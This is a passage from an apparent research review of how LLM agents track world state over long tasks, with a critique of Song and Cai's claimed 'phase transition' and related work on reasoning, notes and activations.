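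With objects and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5, less often at size 10 and never at size 20 or above. Its record of the state usually failed before it took an invalid action. Song and Cai counted the record as lost when its recent average agreement with the true state fell below 50%. In 78% of the failed runs they analysed near the boundary, this happened before the first invalid action, and in the other 22% it happened at the same step. The median lead was two steps. Mean agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 68%, 51% and finally 39% at the action itself. The other worlds and GPT-4o-mini gave similar results.

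This order is partly to be expected, because the agent chooses its actions from the record, so a wrong record will naturally lead to invalid actions. The analysis also favors this order by including only runs in which both failures occurred. It leaves out runs in which the agent took an invalid action while its record stayed above 50%, although these would be evidence that the action failed first. The figures are also hard to reconcile. A median lead of two steps means that in at least half of the runs the record already counted as lost two steps before the invalid action, yet mean agreement at that point was still 68%. The records in the remaining runs would have to be nearly perfect, unless some records recovered or the two calculations used different runs.

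Song and Cai did not correct the record in the middle of a run to see whether the agent would then succeed, so the order of events alone doesn't establish that the bad record caused the failure.

### Is it a phase transition?

Small errors can make success drop sharply, because they compound over the many steps of a long plan. Song and Cai argue instead that accumulating errors would make success decline gradually, and they compare the drop to water that suddenly boils. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small change in step accuracy can greatly change how long a task a model can complete. With 40 steps, a step accuracy of 99.9% gives 96% success, while 91% gives only 2%. If step accuracy fell gradually by nine percentage points between size 5 and size 20, that would therefore produce almost the whole collapse.

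The simplest version of this account assumes that every tracked fact has the same fixed chance of going wrong at each step. Doubling the number of facts would then square the success rate, so an agent that succeeded at most 3% of the time at size 20 could succeed at most 42% of the time at size 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at size 5, so this version fails. Larger tasks must make each fact harder to track or create some other difficulty, such as needing more steps than the limit allows, but neither explanation requires a sudden change.

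Earlier errors can also lead to later ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted mistakes into the earlier answers. Models made more mistakes when they saw more of them. A written record has the same weakness, because each update starts from the previous version. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

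The choice of tasks also made a sharp drop more likely. Song and Cai chose the world with objects and containers for their main tests because only it met all three of their criteria in a pilot. One criterion was that success fell by at least 20 points between some pair of neighbouring levels for both models tested. The sizes in the main grid double each time, so even a fairly smooth decline would look abrupt. A finer scan put the boundary for Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 14. The other estimates were 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o-mini is weaker than GPT-4o but failed at a larger size, which contradicts the claim that stronger models fail later.

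Song and Cai use "phase transition" only to mean a steep drop on their grid, and "steep drop" describes the data just as well. They say they are not claiming a phase transition in the physics sense, where the change becomes fully sharp only as the system grows without limit and researchers look for it by checking how the change sharpens with size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had already reported such drops in reasoning models, whose performance declined gradually on harder puzzles until it collapsed at a threshold that differed from model to model.

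### Notes, fresh reasoning and activations

If losing a correct record were the main problem, supplying one should solve it. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Sometimes a message announced that a file's lock had been toggled but didn't give the new setting, so the agent had to work out the current state from the history.

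Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked file. With reasoning, the figure was about 2%, even when the researchers deleted all earlier reasoning from the prompt, so most of the benefit came from reasoning when choosing each action. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old notes can cause errors when the world changes. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later message announced a toggle. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the now locked file 31 times with its notes and only 10 times without them. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file 21 times.

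Giving Qwen3-8B a correct table of all the locks just before the decision helped less than letting it reason. On a set of saved prompts, 49% of its attempts without reasoning broke the rule. The table lowered this to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. The model often moved a file that the table listed as locked, so it failed to apply the precondition even when given the state. A better record alone might therefore not be enough for Song and Cai's agents either.

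Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped the reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the other history, it moved the file in 43. In those cases, the action followed the reasoning over the facts in the prompt. This effect is far larger than any that Kharlapenko and colleagues achieved by altering activations, though replacing a whole line of reasoning is also a much larger intervention.

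Activations still matter, because the network uses them to read the text and compute what follows from it. But if the model doesn't reason first, the state read from it may be out of date. When Qwen3-8B was asked directly whether a file was locked, it was almost always right if the setting had not changed since the prompt last stated it. After an odd number of toggles, its answers favoured the old setting, ranking a locked file above an unlocked one only 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

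### A world model before the reasoning starts?

QwQ had learned something about Blocksworld before it saw any of the puzzles, since it recognised the game when random strings replaced the usual names. It could not have learned in advance that "attack" means picking up a block. When it failed with "plant" and "harvest", it had not connected the new names to rules it could otherwise use.

*Reasoning as State Transition* reports that post-training only slightly improves a model's initial representation of a problem, and that the representation shifts continuously while the model writes. Training in reasoning therefore seems to add less to the initial representation than to how it changes afterwards. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* traces one reasoning habit, going back to correct a step, partly to a direction already present in the base model's activations.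 Both results fit the finding that QwQ's base model adapts to new names when it reads QwQ's reasoning.

A model that works out the rules as it reasons can therefore have a world model of the renamed domain by the end without having had one at the start. It has one in the behavioural sense if its answers after reasoning agree with the rules, but whether it has one in the representational sense may change from one token to the next. Researchers could test this by probing the model at the end of the prompt, and again after 7,000 tokens of reasoning, for whether "attack A" is applicable. If the probe succeeded at the first point, the model would have understood the rules on reading them and used the reasoning mainly to search for a plan.
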